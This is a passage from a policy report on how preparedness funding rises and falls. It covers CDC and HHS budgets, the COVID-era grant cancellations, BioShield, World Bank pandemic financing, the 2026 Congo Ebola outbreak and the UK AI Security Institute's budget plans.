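The supplemental funded a deliberate attempt to build similar capacity. Government Executive reported that CDC had trained more than 115 frontline disease detectives in Liberia, and that Cameroon had cut its response time for recent outbreaks of cholera and bird flu from eight weeks to 24 hours. According to CDC, the share of medical samples in Liberia that reached a laboratory within a day rose from 25 percent to about 80 percent after couriers began carrying them by motorcycle. These changes are impressive, but the agencies and their supporters chose the examples.

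GAO compared scores from 2016 or 2017 with scores from 2019 for up to 31 kinds of capacity in the 17 main partner countries. Scores ran from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity that a country could sustain while helping others). Of 463 scores, 195 rose, 230 stayed the same and 38 fell. Laboratories had the most declines, partly because some of the later assessments scored animal health separately and GAO used the lower result.

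The comparison has two serious weaknesses. Outside experts took part in nearly all the first assessments, but the 2019 scores came from US officials in the country teams, some of whom worked for the agencies running the programmes. GAO also had no comparison group of similar countries without American help, so it could not separate the effect of this money from the work of other donors and the countries themselves.

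The 2019 scores also suggest that much of the progress depended on continued funding. Nearly half were at level 3, which means that a capacity exists but may not last, for instance because it has no secure funding. Fewer than a quarter were at level 4 or 5. Some handovers did succeed. Vietnam's government took over an influenza surveillance system from CDC in 2016, and in Ethiopia a committee that coordinated human and animal health was still meeting after the USAID project that had helped establish it ended.

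## COVID-19 and the decline of preparedness capacity by 2026

Congress voted far more money for COVID-19 than for anthrax, influenza or Ebola, and a small part of it paid for capacity meant to last. The decline that followed differed from the funding cliff after Ebola because Congress kept CDC's regular budget almost level while the executive branch cancelled grants and the agency lost more than a quarter of its staff.

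### The preparedness share of COVID-19 spending

GAO put federal COVID-19 relief at about $4.6 trillion, most of it economic support for households, businesses and state governments. CDC handled much less, receiving $25.2 billion directly by April 2024 and administering more than $40 billion from another HHS account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). State, tribal and local agencies received $59.6 billion in CDC's COVID-19 grants, including some regular funding.

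Much of this funding paid for response, such as testing and vaccination. The clearest preparedness money came from the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, which funded some general public health work not tied to the pandemic. CDC used roughly $3.5 billion from that act, plus regular appropriations, to start its Public Health Infrastructure Grant in fiscal year 2023. The agency expects to award $5 billion over five years, nearly all of it to 107 health departments for hiring staff and modernising data systems.

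The grant will end on 30 November 2027, and the Congressional Research Service warns that there may then be no money to keep the staff the grant pays for. The grant averages $1 billion a year, while Congress provided $360 million in regular funding for infrastructure and capacity in 2026. The administration requested $260 million for 2027, according to NACCHO, the association of local health officials. Unless Congress raises the regular funding, health departments will face a sudden drop in funding like the one CDC's overseas offices faced in 2019.

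CDC's core budget also grew, by 9 percent in fiscal year 2022 and 11 percent in 2023, after a decade of little change. Almost all of that increase remained in cash terms three years later, so it lasted better than the state grants did after 2003. But prices rose by roughly a fifth between 2021 and 2026, so little of the increase remained in real terms. The core budget also covers chronic disease, injuries and much else, and only about a tenth of it goes to CDC's preparedness and response account.

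### Plans, rescissions and a lapsed law

The Biden administration sought much larger sums. In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, and in March 2022 it asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years. Congress funded neither in full. COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day when the first plan appeared, which suggests that political support for preparedness funding may fade well before an emergency ends. The 2021 plan was also held back by its dependence on a large social spending bill, where it competed with many other programs for money.

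Congress then began to take money back through the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which settled a dispute over the federal debt limit. The act rescinded $27 billion in COVID-19 funds that agencies had not yet committed (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis*, 2025). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that $1.5 billion of this came from CDC. Congress did not rescind money that agencies had already committed to states with approved budgets and work plans.

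Many provisions of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which sets the terms of the main preparedness grants to states and hospitals, expired at the end of September 2023. The act authorizes these grants but does not fund them, so Congress could keep appropriating money after the lapse. Funding for health departments through the Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) program stayed level from 2024 to 2026. The lapse is better evidence that Congress gave preparedness little attention than that funding fell.

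By 2024, Trust for America's Health was warning that health security gains made during the pandemic were at risk as COVID-19 funding ended. Some decline was therefore likely whoever won that year's election.

### The grants cancelled in March 2025

On 24 March 2025, HHS moved to cancel more than $12 billion in grants to state and local agencies. About $11.4 billion of this came from the CDC, and most of the rest was for mental health and addiction services. HHS argued that the pandemic was over and that it should stop paying for the response.

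All of the $11.4 billion came from COVID-era laws. Recipients had not yet spent it, but the government had already committed it to them. HHS had approved continued use of the grants after the public health emergency ended in May 2023, and some ran until 2026 or 2027. The unspent money was not necessarily spare, as with the Ebola balances that Congress argued over in 2016.

McKillop and colleagues trace $8.9 billion of the cancelled money, or 78 percent, to CDC's Epidemiology and Laboratory Capacity grants, which support disease surveillance and public health laboratories. During the pandemic, these grants paid for COVID-19 testing as well as equipment and data systems that would be useful in any outbreak. A large part of the cancelled money was therefore for preparedness, but the exact share is hard to determine, and counting the whole $8.9 billion would overstate the loss.

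A court blocked part of the cancellation. Twenty-three states and Washington, D.C. sued, and on 16 May 2025 Judge Mary McElroy barred the administration from making the cuts while the case proceeded, according to Healthcare Dive. Colorado alone had $229 million at stake, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2025). The administration appealed in July but dropped the appeal about two weeks later, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Termination of Public Health Grants*. McElroy's order covered only the places that had sued, leaving out 27 states, so it protected less than the $11 billion cited in news reports, which is roughly the national total.

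As of 13 May 2026, HHS listed 444 terminated CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about half of the $11.4 billion, and the court order may explain much of the difference. The HHS list covers every CDC grant terminated since January 2025, including any unrelated to COVID-19, so it is only a rough guide to what the states permanently lost.

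The speed of the cancellation also did harm. Katherine Wells, the public health director in Lubbock, Texas, told McKillop and colleagues that six months' notice would have given her time to find ways to keep the work going. By contrast, CDC's country directors had twenty months' warning that their Ebola money would end.

### Level funding and a smaller CDC

For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting the combined budget of CDC and a small sister agency for toxic substances by 53 percent. Congress refused, and in early February 2026 it passed a law that kept their combined core budget within 0.2 percent of the previous year's. Trust for America's Health puts CDC's funding, without the sister agency, at about $9.1 billion.

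In the same report, published in September 2026, the group found that CDC's workforce fell by about 3,600, or 28 percent, between the end of fiscal year 2024 and May 2026. Federal personnel data support this figure. The table uses those data, as cited in the *State of CDC Workforce Report*, and budget figures from the Congressional Research Service.

| | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
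| Core budget, including the sister agency | $9,248 million (FY2025) | $9,227 million (FY2026) | -0.2% |
| CDC preparedness and response account | $938 million (FY2025) | $913 million (FY2026) | -2.7% |
| CDC employees | 12,934 (January 2025) | 9,453 (March 2026) | -27% |

The new administration froze hiring on its first day, and in February 2025 about 750 recently hired or promoted CDC employees received dismissal notices. Others across HHS accepted offers to resign or retire early. In April, HHS began eliminating about 2,400 CDC positions, though it brought back more than 450 people in June. Some of the cuts directly affected outbreak work. According to McKillop and colleagues, the February dismissals included fellows from training programmes that had helped with tuberculosis outbreaks in Kansas City. HHS also closed CDC's viral hepatitis laboratory, leaving samples from ongoing outbreaks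 untested.

Staff losses at CDC can disrupt the delivery of funds even when the budget is level, because about 80 percent of the agency's domestic budget goes to states, local governments and other organisations. Before a health department can use this money to hire a laboratory technician, the White House budget office has to release it, and CDC staff have to review an application, issue the grant and make the payments. The department also has to believe that the funding will continue.

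NewsNation's *CDC funding changes inject 'chaos' into local health programs* reported that the White House released CDC's money one month at a time for much of 2025, and that health officials rushed to spend what they had before it expired on 30 September. Trust for America's Health's *Recent Trends among Selected HHS Programs* (2026) warned that some funded programmes may lack the staff to review grants and pay them out. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, told Trust for America's Health that local health leaders no longer assume that money in a budget will stay there.

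The size of the delivery gap is much less certain than its existence. A 28 percent loss of staff may have reduced preparedness by less than 28 percent, because many of those who left worked on other subjects, such as smoking or workplace safety. CDC may also have employed more people than it needed to manage some grants. Measuring the gap would require data on how late grants arrived, how many posts they paid for and how many samples laboratories tested, compared with earlier years. The available evidence is mostly testimony from officials and warnings from an advocacy group. For example, Trust for America's Health's *Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies at Risk* (2026) found that states varied widely in readiness and warned that federal disruption could weaken them, but this warning is a forecast, not a measured decline.

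Congress evidently thought the problem was real, and its 2026 law made the funding amounts for more than 160 CDC programmes legally binding. Earlier laws had left most of these amounts to accompanying reports. The 2026 law also required HHS to support enough staff to meet its legal duties and to give Congress at least three days' notice before ending a grant. However, the law set no minimum number of staff, and CDC was still about 28 percent smaller three months later.

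### The 2027 request and the agencies' estimate of need

The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 again proposed cutting the CDC's budget, by 18 to 41 percent depending on how programme transfers are counted. The request of $5.485 billion is 41 percent below the 2026 budget, but much of the difference is money for programmes that would move to other parts of HHS. The Congressional Research Service puts the cut at 18 percent after adjusting for the moves, but this does not fully count cuts to the programmes being moved. Trust for America's Health tracks funding for those programmes after the move and estimates a cut of about $2.86 billion, or 31 percent.

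The 2027 request's most important proposal for preparedness is to cut PHEP from $735 million to $350 million, or by 52 percent. The administration had proposed cutting emergency preparedness funding by the same proportion for 2026, but Congress rejected that cut. The 2027 request would still maintain or increase funding for some kinds of infectious disease surveillance, immunization and global health. Congress had not passed a final 2027 budget by August 2026.

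Every year HHS agencies must estimate how much they would need over five years to develop and stockpile vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from ASPR, the HHS agency in charge of emergency preparedness, puts the need at $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026, the agencies would receive about half of that. The table shows where the shortfall would be, in millions of dollars.

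| | President's request, 2026 | Estimated need, 2027 | Five-year shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced development (BARDA) | 1,783 | 13,735 | 27,862 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 750 | 2,052 | 4,244 |
| National Institutes of Health | 3,497 | 3,546 | 297 |
| CDC | 410 | 742 | 1,116 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 234 | 234 | 0 |

More than four-fifths of the shortfall is at BARDA, the part of ASPR that pays companies to turn promising research into approved products. ASPR warns that an approved product with no other market may disappear if the government cannot afford to buy it for the stockpile, and that the government may then lose what it spent on development.

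The estimate is a poor guide to how much the government should spend, because the agencies made it without weighing preparedness against other uses of the money. It also leaves out emergency supplementals. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised it for lacking a cohesive plan, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. It does show how far official requests fall below the specialists' estimates. For 2027 the agencies estimate that BARDA and the stockpile alone need $15.8 billion, but in its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, ASPR requests $3.3 billion for its entire budget, $355 million less than in 2026.

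Some capacity has continued to grow. By March 2026, BARDA had supported 110 products or uses that won approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, up from 86 in January 2024. These gains came from years of earlier funding, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the recent cuts.

### Health aid and the 2026 Ebola outbreak

Aid budgets were shrinking too. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated in 2025 that global health aid had fallen from about $80 billion in 2021 to about $39 billion. Part of the fall came from the expected end of COVID-19 response funding, and preparedness had always been a small share of the total. Even so, preparedness programmes had to compete for much less money, including those that relied on the Pandemic Fund, a World Bank fund that gives grants to poorer countries. The UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting on pandemics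 on 25 September 2026, three years after its first on the subject. Such meetings can produce promises, but each government must still fund them from its own budget.

By then a large Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The authorities had declared it in May, and the cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 7,890 confirmed cases and 3,799 deaths by 23 September and called it the largest Ebola outbreak ever recorded in the country (The Rio Times, *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases*, 2026). The WHO's count reached 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November (Infokava, *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000*, 2026). The Congolese government reported 12,484 cases and 6,162 deaths as of 1 December (WAM, *Ebola death toll reaches 6,162 in DR Congo, cases exceed 12,000*, 2026). Only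 the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more people.

The largest sum reported for the Ebola outbreak is an appeal, which donors may not meet in full. In November the World Health Organization and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said they needed $1.576 billion over the next six months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). Most of the money in this "preparedness and response plan" is probably for response, since there are hundreds of new cases a week and the plan covers only six months. A joint statement by international agencies reported delays in paying frontline health workers, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

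The response has built some capacity that could outlast it. According to the same statement, the number of laboratories able to diagnose the virus had grown from two to more than two dozen. Whether these laboratories last, as Nigeria's polio centre did, depends on who pays for them after the outbreak.

News reports up to early December describe appeals and emergency work but mention no new preparedness appropriation like the roughly $900 million that Congress approved in December 2014. It may be too early to call this neglect, because in 2014 Congress acted about nine months after the West African epidemic became known. CDC also had $541 million in a reserve fund in March 2026, which it could spend on an infectious disease emergency without a new vote.

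### Neglect and hostility

Neglect explains the unfunded 2021 and 2022 plans reasonably well, and it would explain the loss of the infrastructure grant if Congress let the money run out in 2027. The 2023 rescissions came out of a fight over the federal debt, in which money that agencies had not committed was easy to cut.

The events of 2025 and 2026 look different, because officials stopped spending that was already under way, including the $11.4 billion in grants that HHS canceled. The staff cuts were also deliberate, though they were part of a wider effort to shrink the federal government and not aimed at preparedness in particular. Neglect and deliberate cuts can overlap. HHS's argument that the pandemic was over is the kind of reasoning the neglect theory predicts, and it may have persuaded more people in 2025 than it would have in 2021.

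On 11 February 2026, eight days after the 2026 budget became law, California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota sued to stop HHS from cancelling $600 million in their public health grants. All four states have Democratic leaders (Schoenbaum, *Judge temporarily blocks HHS from rescinding public health grants*, 2026), and they alleged that the White House budget office had singled them out for cuts. Judge Manish Shah blocked the cuts in March, although he noted that the record contained no formal memo announcing such a policy (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Halts Cuts to Public Health Grants, Cites Blue State Risks*, 2026). If the allegation is right, the administration made the cuts to punish political opponents, and the health programmes were incidental.

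Funding lost through neglect needs a different remedy from funding cut out of hostility. If money is likely to lapse through neglect, Congress can move the programme into the base appropriation, as it did for CDC's overseas work in 2018. A new outbreak may also bring the money back, as when the Trump administration dropped its proposed Ebola rescission that year after the disease returned. It is not yet clear whether an outbreak would have the same effect on the current administration, which made its 2027 request before the outbreak in Congo.

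A regular appropriation gives less protection when the executive branch does not want to spend it. Shah, citing a 2025 Supreme Court decision, wrote in his *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that his court had no power to make the government pay money owed under a federal grant. A health department with an appropriation and a signed grant may therefore still be unable to get a court like his to order payment.

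## Funding arrangements meant to outlast an outbreak

Since 2004, Congress and international donors have tried several ways of committing preparedness money in advance so that it would not depend on each year's budget. The fund with the strongest legal guarantee received about half the money originally planned for it, while some programmes that rely on yearly appropriations have grown.

### Project BioShield

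President Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003 to create a market for drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack. Companies had little reason to develop a new smallpox treatment, for example, because nobody has smallpox and the government would be the only large buyer. Under a 2004 act, HHS can agree to buy a drug or vaccine up to ten years before it is ready (eight before 2013) and fix the quantity and price. The Department of Homeland Security must first determine that the threat could affect national security. HHS can pay up to half of the contract early, as the company meets development milestones.

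Congress funded the purchases with an advance appropriation, which is money voted now for use in later years. It voted all $5.593 billion for fiscal years 2004 to 2013 at the start, because a promise to buy a vaccine in eight years is worth less if Congress can decline to fund it in year three.

Later Congresses cancelled or transferred $2.291 billion of Project BioShield's funding, about 41 percent of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014).

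| Use of the advance appropriation | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for drugs and vaccines | about 3,300 | 59% |
| Advanced development at BARDA | 1,825 | 33% |
| Basic research at the National Institutes of Health | 304 | 5% |
| Pandemic influenza | 137 | 2% |
| Cancelled outright | 25 | under 1% |

Almost all of the transferred money stayed in biodefence or pandemic work, so the field lost far less than BioShield did. But the transfers meant that Congress didn't have to find new money, and it didn't directly fund BARDA's work on these threats until 2014.

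HHS made the transfers easier by spending slowly. It committed an average of $330 million a year, against the $560 million Congress had planned. Its first contract, worth $879 million, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen. HHS canceled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a milestone, and the company kept only about $2 million. Because the appropriation ran for years, HHS could spend the rest on other products. In September 2013, the last month before the money expired, HHS committed at least $315 million, nearly as much as in an average year.

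In 2014 BioShield moved to annual funding. Congress provided $255 million, about a quarter below the earlier rate of spending, with no expiry date. Developers had argued that advance funding helped them win over investors and their own managers. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Defense Department and NASA manage complex, multiyear purchases with annual appropriations. It added that a longer advance appropriation may give later Congresses more chances to move the money elsewhere.

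Annual funding seems to have done less harm than the developers feared. BioShield's budget reached $820 million by 2023 and $850 million by 2026, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). Prices rose roughly 40 percent between 2014 and 2026, so most of the increase was real. HHS had awarded contracts for 12 products by 2014, and by 2025 BioShield had supported 39, four short of its target.

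### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, created a fund for prevention and public health with its own permanent appropriation. Such funding is called mandatory because the original law provides it each year without a new vote. Public health advocates had wanted this kind of guarantee. The act provided $500 million for 2010, rising to $2 billion in 2015 and every year after.

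Congress then amended the fund five times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024), the original law would have provided $23 billion from 2010 to 2023, but agencies received about $12.3 billion, or 53 percent.

The guarantee helped make the fund a target for cuts. Congress often looks for savings elsewhere to offset the cost of a new bill. Official projections count a permanent appropriation as future spending, so cutting it produces savings for many years ahead. Most of the laws that reduced the fund did so in the section listing these offsets.

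In 2013 the Obama administration also redirected $454 million, almost half of the fund's total for that year, to help people enrol in health insurance, arguing that insured people get more preventive care. Both supporters and opponents of the fund objected. Since 2014 Congress has specified how agencies must use the money, and the allocations have been fairly steady.

It is harder to tell whether the fund added anything to public health spending. CDC has received most of the money, but up to 2023 its core budget never exceeded the 2010 level in real terms. Advocates complain that Congress used the fund to replace regular appropriations, and the 2026 budget fits that complaint well. CDC's share of the fund rose by $212 million that year while its regular appropriations fell by $232 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The $212 million was therefore not new money, though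 this does not prove that the fund achieved nothing, because CDC might have received even less without it.

Much of the fund also goes to work with little connection to outbreaks, such as preventing smoking. Its most relevant use is probably immunisation, since it provided 61 percent of the budget for CDC's immunisation programme in 2023.

The Prevention and Public Health Fund has survived several attempts to abolish it. Congress passed a bill to repeal it, but Obama vetoed the bill and the House failed to override the veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund*. The Trump administration's 2027 budget also proposes abolishing the fund.

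### CDC's rapid response reserve

Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund in 2018, after federal disaster relief had been unavailable for the health department's response to H1N1, Ebola and Zika. The CDC can use the reserve once the health secretary declares a public health emergency. The secretary can also release money before an emergency, after determining that one could soon occur and affect national security or Americans' health.

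The reserve has received $875 million since 2019, including $600 million from two COVID-19 supplemental appropriations in March 2020. Its regular appropriation fell from $85 million in 2020 to $10 million in 2021, soon after the supplementals had filled the reserve, and has been $25 million a year since 2024. CDC has used the reserve for COVID-19, mpox and several Ebola outbreaks in Africa.

The reserve still held $541 million in March 2026, almost twice the $275 million total of all its regular appropriations. Unless other agencies repaid money into it, at least $266 million of that balance must have come from the 2020 supplementals, so some of the money from the height of the panic was still available six years later. However, the reserve pays for responding quickly to outbreaks and does not employ laboratory staff between them.

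The United States already has a reserve of this kind, the older Public Health Emergency Fund, but creating it in law was not enough to keep money in it. The fund has received no appropriation for many years, and its balance is $56,508.

### The World Bank's two funds

The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, for which Jim Yong Kim had struggled to find donors, began in 2017. Its insurance part could pay up to $425 million over three years. Investors bought bonds that paid high interest, and they would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For Ebola, these included at least 250 deaths in total and at least 20 in a second country.

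The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful died in neighbouring Uganda, so the facility's insurance paid nothing. The facility's smaller cash fund, which had looser rules, provided about $61 million. Defenders of the facility could fairly say that the insurance was meant for outbreaks that crossed borders and the cash was for the rest. Critics replied that money is best spent before an outbreak crosses a border.

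COVID-19 met the conditions only at the end of March 2020, because the rules required a twelve-week wait and evidence that cases were still growing. By then the disease had killed more than 30,000 people worldwide. The facility paid a total of about $196 million to 64 poorer countries. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired that summer.

Fixed numerical conditions let investors know what they are insuring, which they need, and keep payouts from depending on a politician's goodwill. By contrast, the health secretary can release money from CDC's reserve early but can also choose not to.

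Fan and colleagues note that insurers can offer lower premiums to countries that invest in prevention, which gives governments a reason to act before an outbreak. But donors paid the facility's premiums, so a country that improved its laboratories saved nothing on them.

The Pandemic Fund, which began in 2022 and is hosted by the World Bank, is closer to what preparedness requires because countries can receive grants without an outbreak occurring first. The grants pay for surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that these countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding for preparedness. Donors had pledged about $1.4 billion by the fund's launch, or 13 percent of one year's gap. Grants are supposed to attract money from recipient governments and other lenders, so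 the fund was never likely to fill the gap alone.

In 2024 the fund sought another $2 billion. By the end of October, donors had pledged nearly half of that, including up to $667 million from the United States, a third of the target. The American pledge still depended on Congress to appropriate the money. As with the World Health Organization's contingency fund, each donor can leave the cost to others. Fan and colleagues add that governments tend to prefer immediate rewards to future ones. Because both reasons apply all the time, they explain low funding better than they explain its rise and fall.

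### Programmes that grew or held their funding

BARDA's budget does not easily fit a universal cycle of panic and neglect. Congress transferred $275 million to it from BioShield in an act of March 2009, before anyone had identified H1N1. It transferred $305 million in 2010 and $415 million in each of the next three years, then provided $415 million directly in 2014. The transfers partly shielded BARDA from the spending caps of those years because they came from money Congress had already appropriated. This protection ended in 2014, when Congress had to find new money for both BARDA and BioShield.

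By 2026 BARDA's budget was two and a half times as large in cash terms. The Ebola, Zika and COVID-19 outbreaks during that period may have caused some of the growth. The table shows recent appropriations in millions of dollars, using figures from ASPR.

| Fiscal year | BARDA | Project BioShield | Strategic National Stockpile | Pandemic influenza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 950 | 820 | 965 | 328 |
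| 2024 | 1,015 | 825 | 980 | 328 |
| 2025 | 1,015 | 825 | 980 | 308 |
| 2026 | 1,050 | 850 | 1,000 | 308 |
| 2027 (request) | 760 | 725 | 1,000 | 308 |

The 2027 row includes staff costs that the administration wants to move to a different budget line. The proposed cut to BARDA is about $290 million, or 28 percent. Leaving out those staff costs would make it look like $396 million.

Three years after the COVID-19 emergency ended, none of the first three programmes had had its funding cut in cash terms. The increases for BioShield and the stockpile were probably smaller than inflation, so their funding probably didn't grow in real terms. All three still fared much better than the grants to states and hospitals did after 2003.

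Even so, the stockpile may have a delivery gap. It holds $11.9 billion worth of drugs, vaccines and equipment, and has to replace many of them as they expire. It is due to add up to thirteen newly developed products by 2029. ASPR (2026) says the stockpile's budget has not kept pace with the cost of everything it is supposed to hold. In 2025 the stockpile retired its kits for setting up temporary hospitals and its packages of supplies for delivery within 12 hours. It also closed three warehouses, which ASPR expected to free $48 million in 2026 for other priorities. Some of these changes may have been sensible.

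### Suppliers, security, stocks and law

BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile differ from grants to health departments in several ways that could explain their better record. The table compares them with the other instruments. Some entries are judgement calls, particularly those for security, because almost any outbreak can be described as a security threat.

| | Commercial suppliers | Security rationale | Stock to replace | Money guaranteed ahead | Outcome |
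|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until 2013 | Grew after 2014 |
| BARDA | Yes | Yes | No | No | Grew |
| Stockpile | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Held since 2023 |
| Prevention fund | Some | No | No | Yes | About half of plan |
| CDC reserve | Few | Partly | No | No | Large balance remains |
| World Bank insurance | Investors | No | No | For three years | Ended |
| Pandemic Fund | Few | No | No | No | Far below need |
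| State and hospital grants | Few | Yes | Little | No | Fell |

Companies that sell to the government have a reason to defend these budgets, and they can organise more easily than the scattered public that benefits from surveillance. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), a coalition that lobbies for biodefence funding, asked Congress to raise BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile by a combined $1,168 million for 2026. Congress added $80 million, about 7 percent of the request. The Alliance then asked for the same three amounts for 2027. Lobbying may have done more to prevent cuts. The administration had wanted to reduce ASPR's total budget to $2.8 billion, and Congress provided $3.7 billion. But the Hospital Preparedness Program, which has no comparable suppliers, also survived that year, so suppliers' interests don't fully explain what Congress protected.

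BioShield's design supports the security rationale, since it ties purchases to threats that the Department of Homeland Security has identified. That rationale also gives lawmakers a reason to keep paying when no outbreak is in the news. But state and hospital grants also had a security rationale and still shrank, so having one may help a programme without being enough to sustain it.

Neglect is easier to see in a drug stockpile, because officials can show a budget committee its expiry dates and replacement costs. They have no equally simple figure for a health department's loss of two epidemiologists. Yet Ontario let most of its stockpile expire after SARS, while BARDA grew even though it mainly paid for research, so physical stock seems neither sufficient nor necessary for sustained funding.

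Legal mandates have the weakest record. The 2006 act that established BARDA also authorizes the stockpile and sets the terms of the state and hospital grants (Congressional Research Service, 2025), yet these programmes fared very differently. The Prevention and Public Health Fund had a much stronger mandate that included the money itself, but Congress cut it repeatedly. The mandate may still have prevented the fund's abolition, because opponents had to get a repeal through both chambers and past the president, whereas they could have ended an ordinary appropriation by leaving it out of one year's bill.

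The three most durable American programmes all have a security rationale, commercial suppliers and a regular place in the budget. CDC's reserve is an exception to this pattern, since it kept a large balance without a comparable group of suppliers.

This pattern does not establish which feature caused the money to last, because the features occur together. BioShield's record alone cannot separate the influence of companies from fear of an attack. Causation may also run the other way, because steady funding attracts companies that then lobby for more of it. The five instruments are also well known partly because their designs were unusual or their failures were public, so the sample leaves out programmes that ended quietly after a year or two and unremarkable ones that continued. A better test would follow every preparedness programme that Congress created after 2001, including those that closed.

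BioShield's switch to annual funding in 2014 is the closest thing to an experiment, because the program lost its advance funding but kept its purpose and suppliers. Its budget had more than tripled by 2026, which suggests that advance funding was not essential. This growth does not show how the program would have fared if Congress had kept funding it ten years at a time.

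## The UK AI Security Institute's budget from 2023 to 2026

The British government funds its AI Security Institute through departmental spending plans, which ministers can revise from year to year. In October 2025, the government planned to cut the institute's budget slightly and then keep it flat until 2030. A year later, after a series of security incidents involving AI models, it added £120 million.

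### The budget up to 2025/26

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. This was start-up funding, not an annual budget, and only some of it was for safety, since ministers also wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt such models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government promised to maintain its funding at the 2024/25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it needed the money.

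Testing that promise requires a figure for 2024/25, which is hard to find. The institute was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A table in DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a revision of the department's budget during the financial year, shows no research and development (R&D) spending by the institute in 2024/25. DSIT's explanation is that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". But the institute was more than a year old by then and had already changed its name, and DSIT's allocations for 2025/26 called its funding "continued investment". DSIT most likely recorded the earlier spending under another heading, which would make the apparent growth from nothing to £69 million an artefact of the accounts.

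The table sets out the figures. British financial years run from April to March.

| Financial year | £ million | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | No annual figure | £100 million announced as start-up funding |
| 2024/25 | None recorded | Probably under another heading |
| 2025/26 | 66, later 69 | Original and revised plans |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 60 a year | Plan before the October 2026 Budget |

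DSIT explains only changes of more than 10 percent, so it gave no reason for the £3 million increase in 2025/26. The £69 million was still a plan, so actual spending may have differed. It also covers only R&D, so any running costs that DSIT classes differently would be extra. Even the lower figure is several times the US institute's budget of about $10 million.

### Flat funding to 2030

The government's Spending Review of June 2025 gave the institute £240 million, part of £2 billion for a wider plan to develop and use AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025). In its R&D plans that October, DSIT (2025) spread the £240 million evenly over four years, at £60 million a year. Although the total was more than double the £100 million of 2023, the annual amount was 9 percent less than the original budget for 2025/26 and 13 percent less than the revised one.

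Inflation makes the planned fall larger in real terms. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the Bank of England's target, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a fall of 16 percent from £66 million. At 3 percent inflation, the fall would be 19 percent. Measured from £69 million, the fall would be 20 percent at 2 percent inflation and 23 percent at 3 percent.

In a footnote, DSIT describes the £60 million as enough "to maintain current operations", but it does not explain how the institute would do this with less money than in 2025/26. That year's figure may have included some one-off costs, or DSIT may have expected savings. Either way, the plan left no obvious room for growth, although the institute has to keep testing new and more capable models.

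DSIT expected its total R&D budget to grow in real terms, and seven of the nine programmes in its table were due to end the period with more cash than they had in 2025/26. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative research, was due to more than double. The only programmes due to end with less were the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research and space programmes. DSIT expected the EU contribution to fall partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending.

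The plan was also fairly easy to change. DSIT warned that the figures were only a guide and said it might move money between years, take it from programmes that underspent or cut programmes that did not deliver. DSIT needed the Treasury's permission to use savings from ring-fenced budgets elsewhere, and its list of those budgets did not include the institute's. DSIT was discussing new ring fences with the Treasury at the time.

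Planned spending can change greatly within a year under this system. DSIT's planned R&D spending through the Office for Life Sciences in 2025/26 fell from £129 million to £22.3 million between the October plan and the revised budget. Most of that money went to other public bodies, including £43.1 million for the health department and the devolved governments of Scotland and Wales, so the fall is weak evidence of whether the work continued. The same could happen to the institute's line in DSIT's table. By June 2026, the AI Security Institute's official page described it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. If DSIT's later tables omit the institute, an analyst should check for a transfer before recording a cut.

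British ministers therefore have wide discretion over the institute's budget. But the government that announces the money also spends it, and it normally controls a majority in Parliament. Britain is therefore much less likely to face the American problem of 2025, when Congress funded health programmes that the executive wanted to shrink.

### The change of name in February 2025

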